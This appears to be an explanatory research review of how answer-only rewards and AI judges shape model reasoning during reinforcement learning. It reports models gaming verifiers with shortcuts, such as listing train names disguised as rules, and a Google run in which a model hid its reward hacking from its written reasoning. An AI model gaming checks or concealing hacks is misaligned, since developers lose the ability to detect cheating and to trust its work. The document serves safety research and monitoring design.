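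Giving a reward of 0 for anything but a correct answer makes this worse, because a policy that admits it can't solve a question gets no more than one that guesses wrongly. Ren and colleagues tested instructions that discouraged shortcuts and allowed models to give up. As the instructions became stricter, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the share of questions on which the models gave up rose from 0 to 22.5%. The share answered correctly with a sound method fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, though the strictest instructions also stopped the models from solving some problems properly.

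### Can training cause the shortcuts?

Ren and colleagues studied finished models, so their results don't show whether rewards for correct answers cause the shortcuts. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested this directly with logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A weak checker tests only whether the rule gives the right labels, so it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains by name. A stronger checker renames the trains and cars and applies the rule again, so it rejects a list of the old names but still accepts a real rule.

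Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained for about 500 steps, one with a weak checker and one with a stronger checker, with everything else the same. In the run with the weak checker, the rewards from both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, the weak checker's reward kept rising while the stronger one's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the stronger checker, the gap stayed close to zero.

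Finished models used the same shortcut. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano used it 368 times and the full GPT-5 four times. Olmo 3.1, with 32 billion parameters, used it 13 times, while the earlier Olmo 3 model of the same size, which had less of this training, never did. Some models made the list look like a rule, for example by saying a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on through all the cars.

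This is strong evidence that an incomplete check can teach a model to avoid the intended task, but weaker evidence for showing judges the reasoning. The shortcut was in the answer itself, so extraction would have preserved it, and a better test of the answer was enough to remove the incentive. For the question about the bag, a similar test would be to change the number of balls and ask the policy again. Training on many different questions does this to some extent, because a method that works only by coincidence will fail on most of them.

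### Evidence that answer-only rewards improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this idea into a theorem. Let p be the share of responses with correct reasoning. Correct reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning does so with probability β. If μ is the average reward and σ its standard deviation, then in a large group of responses the average advantages under GRPO are:

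- Correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ
- Faulty reasoning: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

If α is greater than β, the average advantage is positive for correct reasoning and negative for faulty reasoning, so training favours correct reasoning even though the grader never reads it. For example, if p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, then μ is 0.41 and σ is about 0.49. The average advantage is then about +1.00 for correct reasoning and −0.43 for faulty reasoning.

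However, the theorem groups all faulty reasoning together. As with exploits of a judge, training reinforces a particular shortcut whenever it earns a reward more often than the average response. In the same example, a shortcut that works 60% of the time has an average advantage of about +0.39. On a hard question where μ is 0.1, a guessing method that works 20% of the time has an average advantage of about +0.33. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce faulty reasoning when it happens to lead to correct answers.

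Wen and colleagues also tested whether reasoning improves in practice. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K responses has the correct answer. Earlier studies had found that an untrained model catches up with a trained one on this measure if both get enough attempts, which suggested that training adds little new ability. Wen and colleagues counted a response only if its reasoning was also correct. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked each solution several times, and they confirmed some of its verdicts on difficult problems by hand.

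On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model clearly outperformed the untrained one at every K up to 1,024. The untrained model had often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics questions and answers in freer forms. It had been trained only on maths problems with whole-number answers.

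The checker was a model, so polished writing could have raised the policy's scores. But the policy had not trained against this checker, so a large effect is less likely.

Wen and colleagues then repeated the training themselves to see how reasoning changed over time. Among responses with correct answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the first steps, but slowly. By step 180, the policy was answering nearly all the easy training questions correctly, but a substantial share of these responses still contained faulty reasoning. Rewarding answers can then do little more on those questions, because most groups contain only accepted responses.

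These results are compatible with those of Helff and colleagues. Rewarding answers improves reasoning on average when faulty methods usually give wrong answers, but it teaches a shortcut when that shortcut keeps giving right ones. For maths questions with answers that are hard to guess, the benefit probably outweighs the harm. Developers have more reason to worry about yes-or-no questions, questions whose answers are small whole numbers, and puzzles whose answers the policy can find by trial and error.

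### Tasks with no short answer

If the task is to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, an extracted answer of "irrational" only repeats part of the question. The proof is the answer, so the judge has to read all of it. The judge also needs the whole response when the task is to explain how vaccines work or to write an essay about the causes of a war. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes training with verifiable rewards as limited to tasks such as maths and competitive programming, and proposes training the model to imitate expert answers instead.

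For open-ended tasks, developers usually have a judge score the whole response, sometimes with a rubric, or check a full proof for errors, as Kong and colleagues did. The judge often has no reference answer it could use to spot a false claim.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained with judges that did not reason before scoring received more and more reward from those judges. But a stronger judge, which the experiment treated as the standard of quality, began to give them lower scores.

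Rewriting an open task to have a short answer makes extraction possible but can change what the policy learns. For example, "Prove that this sum is less than 2" can become "What is the smallest whole number that this sum never exceeds?" A policy can answer the new question by adding up the first hundred terms, without proving the bound.

### Reasoning that nobody grades

Hiding the reasoning from the judge may also keep the policy from learning to hide its guesses. If the policy writes "I can't derive this, so I'll guess 3/10", a judge that sees only 3/10 accepts it, but one that reads the admission may reject it. The policy can then get more reward by guessing without saying so. This would make cheating harder for developers to detect, because they often look for it in a model's reasoning.

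Google reported a similar effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Over the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacking cases in which the model didn't mention the hack rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

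In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is the closest evidence that extraction helps, since extraction also hides the reasoning from the grader. But it comes from one comparison, and a judge that reads the full response only to decide whether the answer is correct may put less pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI had already warned in 2025 that strong supervision of a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it keeps misbehaving.

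Grading only the output doesn't fully protect the reasoning, however. In small experiments, researchers penalized models for mentioning in their final output that they had used a certain form of cheating. The models also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, even though the grader never saw the reasoning and the information was relevant to the task.

Grading only the output can still change the reasoning, likely for two reasons. The same network writes both, so a habit learned in the output can carry over to the reasoning. The output also depends on the reasoning before it. If the model is less likely to mention cheating in its output when its reasoning hasn't mentioned it, then training the output to leave out cheating also trains the reasoning to leave it out.

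The first effect should be weak when the judge sees only an extracted answer such as 3/10, because that answer contains no admission to penalize. The second effect could still occur more mildly. A policy that writes "I'm not sure about this step" is probably wrong more often than one that doesn't, so training may make such remarks rarer even if they are honest. Nobody seems to have measured this for extracted answers. The risk is greater if the developer adds a second reward for the tone or safety of the final response, since the policy may carry that style back into its reasoning.

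Reasoning that nobody grades can also become hard to read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, and QwQ, all trained with outcome rewards, often mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before writing a coherent final response. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Someone looking for signs of cheating can learn little from unreadable reasoning, even if the model has no incentive to hide anything.

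To catch faulty methods, a developer might add a second judge that reads the reasoning only after the first judge has accepted the extracted answer. The second judge could only withhold rewards, so persuasive reasoning could not earn a reward for a wrong answer that the first judge had rejected. Suppose 30 of 100 accepted answers rest on shortcuts, and the second judge makes mistakes as often as Ren and colleagues' panel did. About 58 of the 70 sound solutions and 12 of the 30 shortcuts would keep their reward. The share of rewarded answers that rest on shortcuts would fall from 30% to about 17%.

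That improvement might not last. The panel's error rates come from models that had not trained against it, but this policy would get more reward by making its guesses look like derivations. Training would put direct pressure on its reasoning, as it did in Google's run. It is safer to run the second judge on a sample of accepted responses at each checkpoint and keep its verdicts out of the reward. If the share of shortcuts rises, the developer can replace the questions that are easiest to guess.
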